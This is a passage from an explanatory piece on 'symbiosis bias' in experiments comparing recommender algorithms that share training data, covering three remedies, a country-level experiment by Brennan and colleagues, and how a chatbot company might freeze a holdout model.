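They compared three remedies. The first, training each algorithm only on its own users' data, stops the leak, but each algorithm then has less data than it would after a full launch, which is why the bottom row of the table shows a gain of 0.5 instead of 2. The second also divides the items so that the groups never see the same ones. This separates the groups further but leaves each algorithm with fewer items to recommend. The third assigns whole clusters of similar users to one algorithm. This keeps the algorithms' data intact, but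 clusters still influence each other somewhat and the estimates are less precise. In the main simulations, dividing both users and items reduced the bias most and clustering reduced it least, though the ranking varied with the algorithms and settings.

Brennan and colleagues also found signs of symbiosis bias in an experiment on a large recommender system that assigned whole countries to either an old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published content. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, use of recent content was higher where viewing habits resembled those in countries with the new one. This is consistent with the new algorithm influencing the old one through shared training data, but similar countries may also have followed similar trends for other reasons. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is not fully rigorous.

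A chatbot company can stop this leak by freezing the holdout's model so that it receives no new data. Users can still influence one another, and a frozen model becomes outdated as the world changes. The holdout's results show what would have happened if the company had stopped training. To learn what would have happened if it had kept training the old way, the company would have to continue training the old model on the holdout's data alone. A 1 percent holdout would provide about a hundredth of the data that model would otherwise have had.
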